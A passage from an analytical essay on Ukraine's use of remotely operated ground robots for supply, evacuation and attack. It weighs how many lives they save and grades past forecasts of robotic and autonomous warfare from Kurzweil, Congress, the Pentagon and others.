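The unit behind that attack belongs to the Third Army Corps, one of Ukraine's best-regarded formations and the source of many of the most striking claims about ground robots. Late in 2025 the corps said that a single UGV with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days without soldiers there. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, adds that the robot needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times. It spared people more danger if it drove back to its crew each time than if the crew went out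 to it. Such a long deployment is exceptional, since most attack robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald.

In September 2026 the corps used heavy bomber drones to carry explosive robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots* (2026). This was part of Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive in the north of the Donetsk region. The corps says the operation recovered 277 square kilometres. Robots scouted, attacked and cleared routes, but infantry followed to take the ground.

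The largest robot assault yet reported took place near Lyman, in the same region, and seems to have failed. In early November Russian channels published footage of what they said were 28 Ukrainian ground robots. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports their description of 18 robots with two disposable anti-tank launchers each, two with automatic grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. The Russians claimed they spotted the robots and stopped them with FPV drones and bomb-dropping drones.

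Almost all the information about this attack comes from the Russian side. Ukrainian commanders had not confirmed it by 6 November, and Defence24 treats both the number of robots and the result as unconfirmed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that Russian drones won but thinks it won't matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and another 28 might get through. That is a fair point, since an infantry company that lost 28 soldiers in one attack would take months to recover. But more robots alone won't solve the problem if flying drones, which are faster and usually cheaper, can see them coming across open ground.

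### Has the Third Army Corps replaced a third of its infantry?

In April 2026 Andrii Biletskyi, then commander of the Third Army Corps, set a target of having ground robots replace a third of its infantry on the line of contact within the year. Glavred's *Забрати третину піхоти з фронту* (2026) reports that he thought robots might eventually replace up to half, but that replacing all of the infantry there was not under discussion.

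The deadline has varied. In June Biletskyi's deputy gave autumn as the date for reaching 30 per cent, according to 24 Канал's *НРК до осені мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026), while one of Biletskyi's advisers gave the end of the year in online.ua's *The Third Army Corps plans to replace part of the NRK infantry*. By September the corps still described it as a goal for the end of the year. In October Biletskyi was in charge of a larger grouping of three corps, and Dmytro Rohoziuk had replaced him as commander of the Third Army Corps (*Dmytro Rohoziuk becomes new commander of Third Army Corps, says Biletskyi*).

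The corps has released figures on the share of certain tasks done by robots, which is not a measure of progress towards the target. It says that robots and their operators do about 60 per cent of mine clearance in its area. LondonLovesBusiness' *Ukraine creates 'total panic' with killer robots deep behind enemy lines* reports its claims that uncrewed systems meet up to 80 per cent of infantry support needs in some formations and carry out 90 per cent of frontline evacuations. Even if all this is true, a corps could automate most of its supply runs without taking any riflemen out of the trenches.

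The acting commander of a ground-robot platoon in the corps's 63rd Brigade gave a more modest account that same month. He said in an interview in Novyny.LIVE's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси в ЗСУ* (2026) that a unit still cannot hold a position without an infantryman there, and that robots make the infantryman's job smaller and safer.

It's also unclear what "a third" is a third of. Livingstone (2026), in *We don't have infantry*, reports that Ukrainian frontline units often have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. The Third Army Corps's brigades are short of people too. A brigade with 1,000 infantry posts and 600 soldiers could fill the 400 empty posts with robots and say it had replaced 40 per cent of its infantry, without having moved anyone out of danger. The robots could still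 save lives by making the 600 soldiers less likely to be overrun, but this is a different benefit from the one the target suggests.

### The soldiers behind the machines

People steer most of these robots by remote control. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, from September 2026, describes operators from NC13, the Third Army Corps's attack-robot unit, working in a command centre with handheld controllers. They fired a ground robot's machine gun at a line of trees while watching a black-and-white video feed, and talked to one another over Discord, a chat service.

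In November 2026 soldiers of the Khartia corps announced that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres along a set route without an operator, which they called a world first for a combat mission. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Украина первой в мире вывела на фронт робота под управлением ИИ* (2026), they had scanned the route with a laser beforehand and built a three-dimensional model of it. The robot used its cameras and sensors to recognise the road and obstacles. The soldiers said that the software lets an operator pay less attention to driving and more to mines and FPV drones, and that they expect it to be most useful for evacuating the wounded.

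Until such software is common, robots do more to move soldiers out of danger than to reduce the number needed. CSIS found that a single FPV strike can occupy three to six people. A ground robot's camera shows very little because it is close to the ground, so the crew usually wants a reconnaissance drone overhead, which also needs a pilot. Even with only one operator per robot, the reported attack near Lyman would have needed 28 operators, about as many people as an infantry platoon, plus drone pilots and mechanics.

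Supply robots compare better, since one operator may spare several people a dangerous walk. The Third Army Corps says its robots have moved about 3,300 tonnes in 15,700 missions, an average of 210 kilograms per trip. Delivering that load on foot would take seven soldiers carrying 30 kilograms each.

Operators are safer than infantry, but each army hunts the other's drone crews. Ukrainian forces claim that losses made Rubicon, Russia's elite drone unit, withdraw from the area of Operation Vivaldi. Any count of the lives that robots save has to subtract the deaths of operators and of the mechanics and drivers who bring the robots forward.

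### What ground robots cannot do

NC13's deputy commander told Reuters that a ground robot cannot clear a trench or a building the way infantry can. Armies dig trenches with frequent bends so that one burst of fire cannot sweep their whole length, and soldiers shelter in dugouts off to the side. A robot at the edge can fire along one stretch or explode, but it can't look round the next corner, lift a blanket hanging over a doorway or climb a staircase. Operators may also lose the radio link once the robot drops below ground level. Soldiers still have to go in to check whether anyone is alive.

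Robots also can't easily hold ground. Small groups of Russian soldiers often slip between Ukrainian positions and hide in towns, and Kirichenko argues that only soldiers can find them and hold the ground they retake. Robots rarely clear a trench, and when they do, soldiers still have to follow, at least to change the batteries. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has said that robots already reduce casualties but are not good enough to replace people on a large scale.

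Terrain and enemy attacks stop ground robots too. Wheeled robots work best on dry summer ground, while mud and snow require tracks. Russian drones scatter mines on the robots' routes, and Russian pilots treat the robots as priority targets. A ground robot is slower and easier to see than a small flying drone, but it is harder to spot than a truck and, according to Kirichenko, harder to jam than a flying drone.

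### Getting the wounded out

Evacuating the wounded is the most obvious way a robot can save lives. A wounded soldier normally needs several others to carry him, and a drone can kill all of them. Commanders can also send robots on repeated attempts that would be too dangerous for stretcher teams. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (January 2026) describes the rescue of a soldier with a gunshot wound who was effectively behind Russian positions. Ukrainian forces reached him with a ground robot on the eleventh attempt and brought him out over a 64-kilometre route.

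Robots still carry out only 0.25 to 0.3 per cent of medical evacuations at the front, according to Colonel Ihor Plis of Ukraine's Medical Forces Command in Glavcom's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?* (2026). The wounded mostly leave on foot, in armoured vehicles or cars, or on quad bikes or motorcycles.

Plis's figure is about one three-hundredth of the 90 per cent that the Third Army Corps claims. The two probably measure different things. The corps counts frontline evacuations in its own area, where it has an unusual number of robots. Plis was speaking of all medical evacuations, which may include journeys further back that nobody would want a robot to make. That can explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Plis was not promoting his own unit's robots, so he had less reason to exaggerate, and his figure is the better guide for the army as a whole.

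Plis also said that Russian drones often hit a robot before it reaches the wounded soldier, and that one unit lost five robots in a row on a single mission. Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation* reports a similar case. On most models the patient lies in the open and may have to shoot at drones himself. Robots mostly travel at night or at dawn, and many bring supplies forward before taking a casualty back, so a wounded soldier may wait several days to be evacuated. Bad weather can make evacuation impossible. Alina Mykhailova, who heads a Ukrainian medical unit, told 24 Канал in January 2026 that when that happens, badly wounded soldiers stay at their positions and die.

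A slow journey can also harm the patient. Someone who spends hours alone on a robot may lose a leg that a medic in an armoured vehicle could have saved by loosening or moving the tourniquet in time. Ukrainian medics therefore try to use the robot only for the most dangerous stretch and move the patient to a crewed vehicle as soon as they can.

### How many lives do the robots save?

In Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Robots at work* (2026), the ministry claims only that each mission "can potentially" help protect soldiers' lives and health. That is cautious wording, and it's about as far as a count of missions can go. A rough estimate of the casualties avoided in a month is

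casualties avoided = M × f × r − c

where M is the number of missions, f is the share that people would otherwise have had to carry out, r is the average number of casualties they would have suffered per mission, and c is the number of casualties among the people who operate and support the robots.

Only M is public. October had 31,398 missions. If people would otherwise have made half of those trips (f) at a risk of 1 per cent per trip (r), robots prevented about 157 casualties that month, before subtracting c. If people would have made only a fifth of the trips, at a risk of 0.2 per cent, the figure is 13. If they would have made four-fifths, at a risk of 3 per cent, it is more than 750. All of these assumptions are defensible, and the last pair may be realistic for the worst sectors, such as the area around Pokrovsk, where the BBC reported in November 2025 that robots delivered up to 90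 per cent of supplies to forward positions.

The robots very likely save some Ukrainian soldiers' lives. Supply runs near the front are dangerous, robots make tens of thousands of them, and their operators are further from the enemy than a driver would be. Operator deaths would cancel the benefit only if operators died about as often as the people they replace. The number of lives saved is unknown, though, and the mission count is almost no help in estimating it.

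The uncrewed war as a whole is not saving lives. LB.ua's *Сили оборони уразили понад 4000 ворожих НРК від початку року* (2026) reports the Ukrainian claim that drones killed or severely wounded more than 320,000 Russian soldiers in the year to late November. The figure comes from a warring party and may be too high, but nobody doubts that drones kill on an enormous scale. Ukraine's leaders want heavy Russian losses. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in February that Russia was losing 156 soldiers for each square kilometre it took in the Donetsk region, and that he wanted to raise this to more than 200, which he thought would make further advances impossible. Ukrainians can reasonably regard this as defending themselves against an invasion, but "saving lives" here means saving the lives of one side's soldiers.

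Drones have also harmed civilians near the front. UN human rights monitors reported that in January 2025 short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon. In these attacks the operator is out of danger and often has a clear view of the person the drone is about to hit. This suggests that a safe operator with a good camera won't necessarily spare bystanders, because the operator must also want to spare them. Supply robots pose little threat of this kind, which is another reason to judge them separately from attack drones.

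### Why drones increase the demand for robots

Cheap flying drones created much of the danger that ground robots now keep people away from. Earlier in the war, trucks and armoured vehicles carried supplies close to the front and brought the wounded back. Then cheap cameras and FPV drones let forces watch the roads constantly and attack almost anything that moved. Fibre-optic drones, which radio jammers cannot stop, extended the danger further behind the lines. Ordinary vehicles can now hardly operate within this "kill zone", so units must send either people on foot or a machine.

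Evacuation has slowed for the same reason. Oleh Tokarchuk, a doctor with Ukraine's 10th Mountain Assault Brigade, said in ArmyInform's *We need armored evacuation* (2025) that getting a casualty out took one to three days on average. He wanted more armoured vehicles, and the robots' record so far suggests he was right.

Russia is doing the same. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and late November, including more than 500 in August. The ministry says Russian units that lose their robots have to move supplies using people or scarce armoured vehicles, and lose more of both.

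Each side has a reason to build more robots to protect its soldiers and more drones to destroy the other side's robots. The additional drones make the front more dangerous for anyone still there. A ground robot can save the soldier it replaces even though this competition has made his job far more dangerous than it was in 2022. A rise in robot missions is therefore poor evidence that soldiers are safer, because it may mean that armies have more robots or that the places robots go have become too dangerous for people.

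### What would show a net saving?

Comparing a unit's casualties before and after it receives robots would be misleading, because the front changes in the meantime. Suppose a battalion loses 40 soldiers a month on supply and evacuation, then gets robots and loses 25 a month. Meanwhile, a similar battalion without robots goes from 40 to 50 because Russia has brought in more drones. Judging by the first battalion alone, robots seem to prevent 15 casualties a month, but compared with the second battalion, they prevent 25. If the second battalion's losses had also fallen to 25, the robots would have made no difference.

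Ukraine could make this comparison because its units received robots at different times and Delta records the missions. An analyst with access to the army's casualty records could compare units that began using robots in the spring of 2026 with similar units that began in the autumn. The analyst would have to match the units carefully. The points system helps well-organised units buy more robots, and those units might have lost fewer people anyway, which would make the robots look more effective than they are. If commanders sent robots to the deadliest sectors first, the robots would look less effective than they are.

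The casualty count should cover everyone in the unit, including robot crews and repair teams, not just the people on supply runs. Biletskyi told Reuters that ground robots could make commanders more willing to try daring operations that would otherwise cause heavy losses. Some soldiers spared a supply run by a robot may then take part in an attack that their commander would not otherwise have ordered.

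## How have earlier forecasts of robotic warfare turned out?

Nearly all forecasts of robotic warfare whose dates have passed predicted too much too soon, though they failed for different reasons. In 2000, for example, the US Congress set a goal that a third of the Army's new ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015. In 2026, most ground robots at the Ukrainian front haul supplies while a person steers them by remote control. Some forecasts that gave no date have held up well.

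### Kurzweil's argument from Moore's law

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early speech-recognition systems and became famous for predictions based on exponential trends. In *May the Smartest Machine Win*, a column for librarians, Kurzweil (1993) predicted how computing would change war. He started from Moore's law and from cruise missiles, which could already navigate by recognising landmarks. If computing kept growing exponentially, he argued, flying weapons would eventually find their own targets from anywhere on Earth. Combat aircraft would no longer carry pilots, because the human body limits how sharply a plane can turn. Machines would then fight one another in seconds or milliseconds, too fast for human reflexes, and the side with the better electronics and software would win.

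Kurzweil also imagined two societies having their machines fight in some remote place, such as outer space, and accepting the result. He thought it "entirely possible" that such wars would cause relatively few casualties, though he warned that some strategists would still hold civilians hostage. He expected this several decades into the 21st century, so the forecast isn't strictly due yet.

The technical part of this argument has proved more accurate than the rest. Kurzweil recognized that weapons would need pattern recognition of the kind neural networks provide, as well as the brute-force calculation that was about to beat the best chess players. Some drones now use such networks to steer during the final approach to a target. But his hope for few casualties assumed that a country would give up once its machines had lost. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to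 CSIS, and people on both sides still fight and die in large numbers. He also expected geography to lose almost all its importance, but a row of trees can still cut a drone's radio link.

### What Kurzweil told the Army

Kurzweil gave a keynote address, "Warfighting in the 21st Century", at the Army Science Conference in Orlando at the end of 2004. Shachtman (2004), in *Army Wages War on Modern Menaces*, summed up his outlook as a belief that everything would be "just great". *Robot wars* (Ball, 2005), an interview from the following February, contains claims that are easier to check.

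Kurzweil said there was no reason for a human to be inside a weapon, because an operator could control it from a virtual-reality environment. The weapon could then be smaller, be sent on riskier missions and do without life support, but secure communications would be essential. This was his best forecast. An FPV pilot wearing video goggles is close to what he described. Drones fly most strike missions in Ukraine, and jamming is one of the main threats to them. But he gave no date, and he was mostly describing what was possible. Armed forces still put people inside many weapons, including the F-15E that Iran shot down in April 2026.

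Kurzweil's forecast about dust-sized weapons was much less accurate. The Pentagon's Smart Dust project had built prototypes of tiny reconnaissance sensors, and he said swarms of such devices could carry out offensive missions "in a decade", or by about 2015. No such weapon is publicly known to exist.

Kurzweil probably based the date on a trend he had described to Congress two years earlier. *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) estimated that electronic and mechanical technologies were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each linear dimension. At that rate, a device 10 centimetres long in 2005 would be 1.8 centimetres long in 2015 and about 3 millimetres long in 2025, which is still large for dust. Its volume would fall by a factor of 5.6³, or about 176, each decade, leaving less room for a battery and an explosive charge. A sensor may still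 work at that size, but shrinking a device doesn't make each gram of its battery or explosive more powerful. By the cube-root rule for blast, a charge 176 times smaller would have to explode 5.6 times closer to its target to do the same damage.

Kurzweil also said that in 20 years a commander would probably tell her swarm of weapons to "Take that hill" and leave the tactical details to the swarm. Those 20 years ended in February 2025. People steered the machines in the Ukrainian robot attack near Lyptsi two months earlier, though from a distance it might have looked like what he described. Software that could replace the operators was still missing a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) defines swarming as uncrewed systems coordinating autonomously to accomplish a mission, and says that fielding it would probably require further advances in AI,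 communications or both.

One of Ball's questions assumed that wars of conquest were becoming unlikely, and Kurzweil didn't dispute it. He said that "classical wars" between states would occur less often, because the internet would spread democracy and democracies tend not to fight one another. He expected future conflicts to be mostly with small groups looking for weak points in a society's technology. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an attempt by one state to conquer another. A single war can't refute a claim about how often wars happen, but this one counts against his reasoning, since Russia had plenty of internet access and did not become more democratic.

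### A third of the aircraft by 2010

In section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001 (*Public Law 106–398*), the U.S. Congress made it a goal of the armed forces that one-third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" be uncrewed by 2010 and one-third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. Singer (2009), in *Military Robots and the Laws of War*, describes this as a mandate from Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and says the main reason was a growing belief that the public would no longer tolerate casualties.

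The goals were narrower than they sound. The law defined the deep-strike fleet as the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 uncrewed combat aircraft able to penetrate working air defences. With 60 crewed aircraft, 30 uncrewed ones would make up a third of the fleet. The uncrewed aircraft also had to be recoverable and reusable, which ruled out cruise missiles.

Congress chose the dates before it had a plan for meeting them. In the same section, it told the Pentagon to submit a schedule and a funding estimate by the end of January 2001, and set aside $100 million for programmes run jointly with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and electronics, the Pentagon aimed to develop and field-test uncrewed combat aircraft by the end of the decade. Even if the Pentagon had met that goal,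 a field test in 2010 would not have put dozens of aircraft into service that year.

No uncrewed aircraft of this kind is publicly known to have been in service by the deadline. The Pentagon had merged the Air Force and Navy projects into a $4 billion programme called J-UCAS and put DARPA in charge to protect it from rivalry between the services, according to National Defense, a trade magazine. It cancelled J-UCAS in early 2006. Paisley (2007), in *UAVs (Follow Up)*, thought Congress's goal was worth reconsidering, given the rivalry and the difficulty of landing a 20,000-pound jet on an aircraft carrier without a pilot.

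The Navy kept one of the designs, the X-47B, and in 2013 it landed on a carrier by itself. The Navy then reduced its requirements for the follow-on aircraft and eventually turned the project into the MQ-25, a refuelling tanker, rather than buying an uncrewed stealth bomber. In *Move Fast and Scale*, former Pentagon officials Hicks and Sherman report a common view that the Navy's culture had resisted the bolder design, but they acknowledge that the decisions may have been the wisest course for the programme.

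Meanwhile, Pentagon spending on other drones rose from $284 million in fiscal 2000 to $2.1 billion in fiscal 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. By the early 2010s nearly a third of all American military aircraft were uncrewed, roughly the share Congress had expected. But most were small reconnaissance drones that soldiers launched by hand, a completely different kind of aircraft from the one Congress had in mind.

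### Future Combat Systems

The ground goal depended on a single programme because, under the law, only vehicles bought through the Army's Future Combat Systems counted. The programme was a planned family of light vehicles, robots and sensors linked by one network. The Army wanted to be able to send a brigade anywhere in the world within 96 hours, according to Scientific American's *Future Combat, Part 1*. Slides by the Army's chief scientist, Killion (2004), in *Technologies for 2020 and Beyond*, show vehicles of more than 70 tons being replaced by "fully networked" ones of less than 20.

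A 20-ton vehicle can't carry a heavy tank's armour, so the plan relied on networked information about where the enemy was, which would let crews avoid him or shoot first. Roadside bombs in Iraq exposed the weakness of this plan, because a network can't warn a crew about a bomb nobody has detected. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced the cancellation of the vehicles in April 2009, arguing that their designers had not adequately absorbed the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. In that period, plain armour protected soldiers better than the network did. Gates had also rushed thousands of heavily armoured trucks, known as MRAPs, to those wars, and Hicks and Sherman write that casualties among Americans riding in them were about 75 per cent lower than in Humvees, the lighter vehicles that many of them replaced.

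The electronics caused trouble too. In the month of the cancellation, Popular Science's *The Future of the Military* (2009) described a cynical view that the Army was spending $200 billion and waiting until 2015 to invent an ordinary teenager's mobile phone. The officer in charge of the programme's network replied that phones rely on infrastructure that took decades and hundreds of billions of dollars to build. The reply was fair, since an army can't count on finding phone masts where it fights. The criticism was also partly right, because a programme that fixes its design many years in advance may deliver electronics that are already out of date.

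Congress wanted a third of the Army's Future Combat Systems vehicles to be uncrewed by 2015, but none of the programme's vehicles were in service that year. The Army had no uncrewed combat vehicles from other programmes in regular service either. It did have thousands of bomb-disposal robots, although nobody had set a target for them.

### What the Pentagon's roadmaps foresaw

The Pentagon also published long-range plans. Its *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* presents uncrewed systems as a way to project power while reducing the risk to human life, and notes that the larger drones had flown almost 400,000 hours in Iraq and Afghanistan by October 2006. Its *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* calls for more autonomy, so that the machines need fewer people and depend less on constant high-speed data links. This roadmap predicted very well what would matter. More than a decade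 later, Ukrainian officers gave CSIS much the same reasons for wanting autonomy.

Progress on problems such as weather and range was slower. According to Garamone's *DOD Looks 25 Years Ahead in Unmanned Vehicle Roadmap*, a later roadmap forecast that uncrewed vehicles would have to cope with difficult weather, terrain and distances as the American military turned towards Asia. In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed range and bad weather as open questions about the drones the Pentagon had chosen for the Pacific.

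In November 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the United States was unprepared for drone warfare in Ukraine because "we just didn't imagine it", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. The roadmaps make that excuse look incomplete, because they show that the Pentagon had imagined much of this warfare, including the dependence on data links. It seems to have missed that armies would soon use very cheap, remotely piloted drones by the million.

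### "Years, not decades"

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it. The letter said that deploying autonomous weapons was "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. The signatories based this forecast on the state of AI, which had recently made rapid progress in recognising images.

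The 2015 letter's claim that autonomous weapons would be feasible within "years, not decades" was probably right. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, although it did not establish that any had chosen and killed a person on its own. By 2025, ten years after the letter and about as late as "years, not decades" allows, Ukrainian intelligence was reporting that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets.

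If the test is widespread use of machines like the quadcopter in the letter, the forecast has not come true so far, but it hasn't failed either, because someone could defend "not decades" until 2035. This vague wording makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, so it deserves less credit than one with a date.

### Replicator's missing thousands

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023 to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She called for weapons that are "small, smart, cheap, and many" (Breaking Defense, 2023). She promised to field "attritable autonomous systems at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months (Greenwalt, 2023, *DOD's Replicator Program*). That set a deadline of August 2025 at the latest.

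The promise rested on Ukraine's example and on the idea that the Pentagon could buy products that were nearly ready. Replicator had about $500 million for fiscal 2023 and 2024, enough for 5,000 systems at an average of $100,000 each, so money was not obviously the obstacle. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting such timelines, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal rules.

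He was right. T. S. Allen, who had directed the drone part of Replicator, said after leaving in the summer of 2025 that his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones", with thousands more on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). The exact number is secret. The Congressional Research Service also says "only hundreds", but it cites one former official at the Brookings event where Allen spoke, so this is probably the same testimony, not independent confirmation. DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), relaying The Wall Street Journal, attributes the delay to procurement mistakes and drones that repeatedly failed in tests.

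Supporters say the programme did something more important by changing how the Pentagon buys weapons, according to The Washington Times (2025). There is some evidence for this. Replicator's successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, received about $226 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested nearly $54 billion for it for 2027, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. But part of that increase came from combining existing spending on uncrewed systems, and wars in Ukraine and the Middle East would have pushed budgets up anyway.

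Deliveries of attack drones and uncrewed vessels remain modest. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 systems to its Middle East command that year. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* shows that more than 24,000 of them were for defence against drones. Only about 1,300 were attack drones, and about 100 were uncrewed vessels.

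The next deadline is 2027, by which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "hundreds of thousands" of small drones, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. But a Pentagon official said the programme would have secured fewer than 200,000 by February 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *ONDS, RCAT, AVAV, UMAC Stocks Slide Overnight*. Michael put the country's stockpile at about 500,000 in November 2026. Both figures can be correct only if the stockpile includes many drones from outside the programme.

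### Were the errors alike?

The table grades the main forecasts against events up to December 2026.

| Forecast or target | Due | Outcome | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People need not sit inside weapons (Kurzweil) | No date | Largely right | |
| Dust-sized devices attack (Kurzweil) | About 2015 | Wrong | Batteries and explosives don't improve as they shrink |
| A swarm takes a hill on command (Kurzweil) | About 2025 | Not met | Software not good enough |
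| Fewer classical wars (Kurzweil) | No date | Doubtful | Politics did not follow technology |
| A third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed (Congress) | 2010 | None known | No plan behind the date, cancelled programme |
| A third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed (Congress) | 2015 | None | Depended on one programme |
| Light, networked force (Future Combat Systems) | About 2015 | Cancelled in 2009 | Information could not replace armour |
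| More autonomy, less reliance on data links (2011 roadmap) | By 2036 | Right problem, partly solved | |
| Autonomous weapons feasible (open letter) | "Years, not decades" | Probably right | |
| Thousands of attritable systems (Replicator) | August 2025 | Hundreds | Slow procurement, failed tests |
| Pentagon can't meet Replicator's timeline (Greenwalt) | August 2025 | Right | |

Six of these forecasts had a definite date and missed it, and all six were too early. This is less striking than it looks, partly because Congress's ground goal and Future Combat Systems failed together, which leaves five separate misses. A forecast with a deadline can also fail only by being too early. If Replicator had delivered its thousands of systems in 2024, it would have counted as a success even though the forecast had the timing wrong. The biggest surprise of the period, millions of cheap FPV drones, doesn't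 count as an error because none of these forecasters had set a date for it.

Uncrewed aircraft have generally advanced faster than ground robots, as Congress expected when it set a deadline five years later for ground vehicles. An aircraft meets few obstacles after takeoff, while a ground robot has to deal with mud, ditches and blocked radio signals. The United States was using armed Predators in 2001, but armies began using ground robots for supply on a large scale only in the mid-2020s. Even so, the uncrewed stealth bomber failed too. The early successes were aircraft that flew where nobody could easily shoot them down, and later ones were cheap enough that armed forces could afford to lose them.

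Military institutions have often changed more slowly than electronics have improved. Singer describes an early case, the Army's Aquila reconnaissance drone. The Army planned to spend $560 million on 780 of them, but kept adding requirements such as night vision and resistance to ground fire, each of which made the drone heavier or harder to build. By 1987 it had spent more than $1 billion and had only a few prototypes. The X-47B's carrier landing likewise suggests that technology wasn't the only obstacle to the Navy having an uncrewed bomber, although landing on a ship is much easier than surviving enemy air defences.

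But slow institutions can't explain every delay. Ukraine and Russia have had every reason to hurry since 2022, and Russia faces few legal or ethical restraints on autonomy. If bureaucracy were the only obstacle, at least one of them should have fielded a swarm that can take a hill by itself, but neither has. Ukraine did expect to build between six and seven million FPV drones in 2026. The Pentagon, with far more money, came nowhere near that number. Institutions and a lack of urgency seem to explain most of the shortfall in numbers, while the shortfall in autonomy is mainly technical.

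### Famous forecasts are a poor sample

People remember forecasts that were bold, official or embarrassingly wrong. A dull prediction that came true soon seems to have been obvious, and people quickly forget scepticism that proved wrong. In 2007 a security analyst told Singer that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had proved that technology "doesn't have a big place in any doctrine of future war". That now looks at least as wrong as Kurzweil's dust forecast, but few people would include it in a table of forecasts. The forecasts here are also almost all American, and several come from one man.

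Targets are also hard to judge as forecasts, because they are partly meant to make people work harder. Hicks may have thought it better to promise thousands of drones and get hundreds than to promise hundreds and get fifty. The Third Army Corps's aim of replacing a third of its infantry may work in the same way. Missing such a target shows that the plan was too ambitious, but not necessarily that the people who set it misjudged the technology. Singer's billionfold growth in computing was a prediction, not a target, so the same reasoning does not excuse his arithmetic.

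A fairer test would start with a complete set of forecasts, chosen before anyone knew the results, such as every dated milestone in one edition of a Pentagon roadmap. A researcher could have people who don't know the source grade each milestone, then count how many were met early, on time, late or never. This would give a real error rate, which a collection of famous predictions can't provide.

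## Do today's crude autonomous weapons point to capable ones?

Most forecasts that gave a date for robotic warfare set it too early, but the weapons they described may still arrive. People who expect them often point to how crude today's machines are. In his 2009 talk, Singer called the robots in Iraq the Model T Fords and Wright flyers of their kind and added, "This is the first generation." In August 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, said that a robotic system able to decide whether to harm an enemy already existed. "It's not terribly good. But it's here," he said, as quoted in Scharre's slides, *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*.

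### The first-generation argument

The reasoning behind such remarks goes roughly like this:

1. The first versions of a useful technology are usually poor.
2. Today's autonomous weapons are first versions.
3. The things they depend on, such as processors, sensors and software, are improving fast.
4. Later versions will therefore be good.

Singer believed all of this. Selva observed only that the weapons of 2016 were poor. He wanted to keep people involved in the decision to kill, and he thought robots that nobody could control were "way off in the future".

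The Model T is an odd example of a first version. Ford introduced it in 1908, more than 20 years after Karl Benz built his first car, and it sold in the millions because it was already cheap and dependable. The Wright Flyer is a better example, but people remember both machines because more capable ones followed. Steam cars and passenger airships also had crude early versions that improved for a while, but few people now base predictions on them.

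The second premise is also open to dispute. Homing torpedoes have steered themselves since 1943, and the Harpy has chosen its own radar targets since about 1990, so if those count as the first generation, it has lasted a long time. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, argued in April 2026 that the newer weapons differ in kind. The older ones follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why they fired. The newer ones learn their rules from examples, and nobody can fully predict how they will behave in unfamiliar conditions. This difference makes it fair to call camera-guided weapons a first generation, but it also means that the Phalanx gun's long service is weak evidence of how reliable they will become.

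The conclusion follows from the three premises only if a weapon's performance depends mainly on the things that are improving. Three sets of public contests provide the best evidence that it might.

### Deserts, dogfights and drone races

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle first completed a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after 7.4 miles. In a second race in October 2005, five of the 23 starters finished a 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

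The best distance had grown 18-fold in 19 months. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, it grows only 1.7-fold in 19 months, so most of the improvement came from better software and a great deal of practice. Stanley's lasers measured the ground just ahead, and the car used those measurements to learn which colours in its camera's picture meant safe road further on.

Gradual gains in reliability can also look sudden. Suppose a vehicle breaks down at random, on average once every 10 miles. Its chance of completing 132 miles is e^(−13.2), or about two in a million. If it breaks down once every 200 miles instead, the chance is 52 per cent. People who look only at whether vehicles finish would see no progress until near the end of that twentyfold improvement.

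Progress on driverless cars was slower after Stanley's win. DARPA had given the teams the route as a list of coordinates, and the course had no ordinary traffic. Waymo began offering the general public rides without a driver only in 2020, 15 years after the win, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

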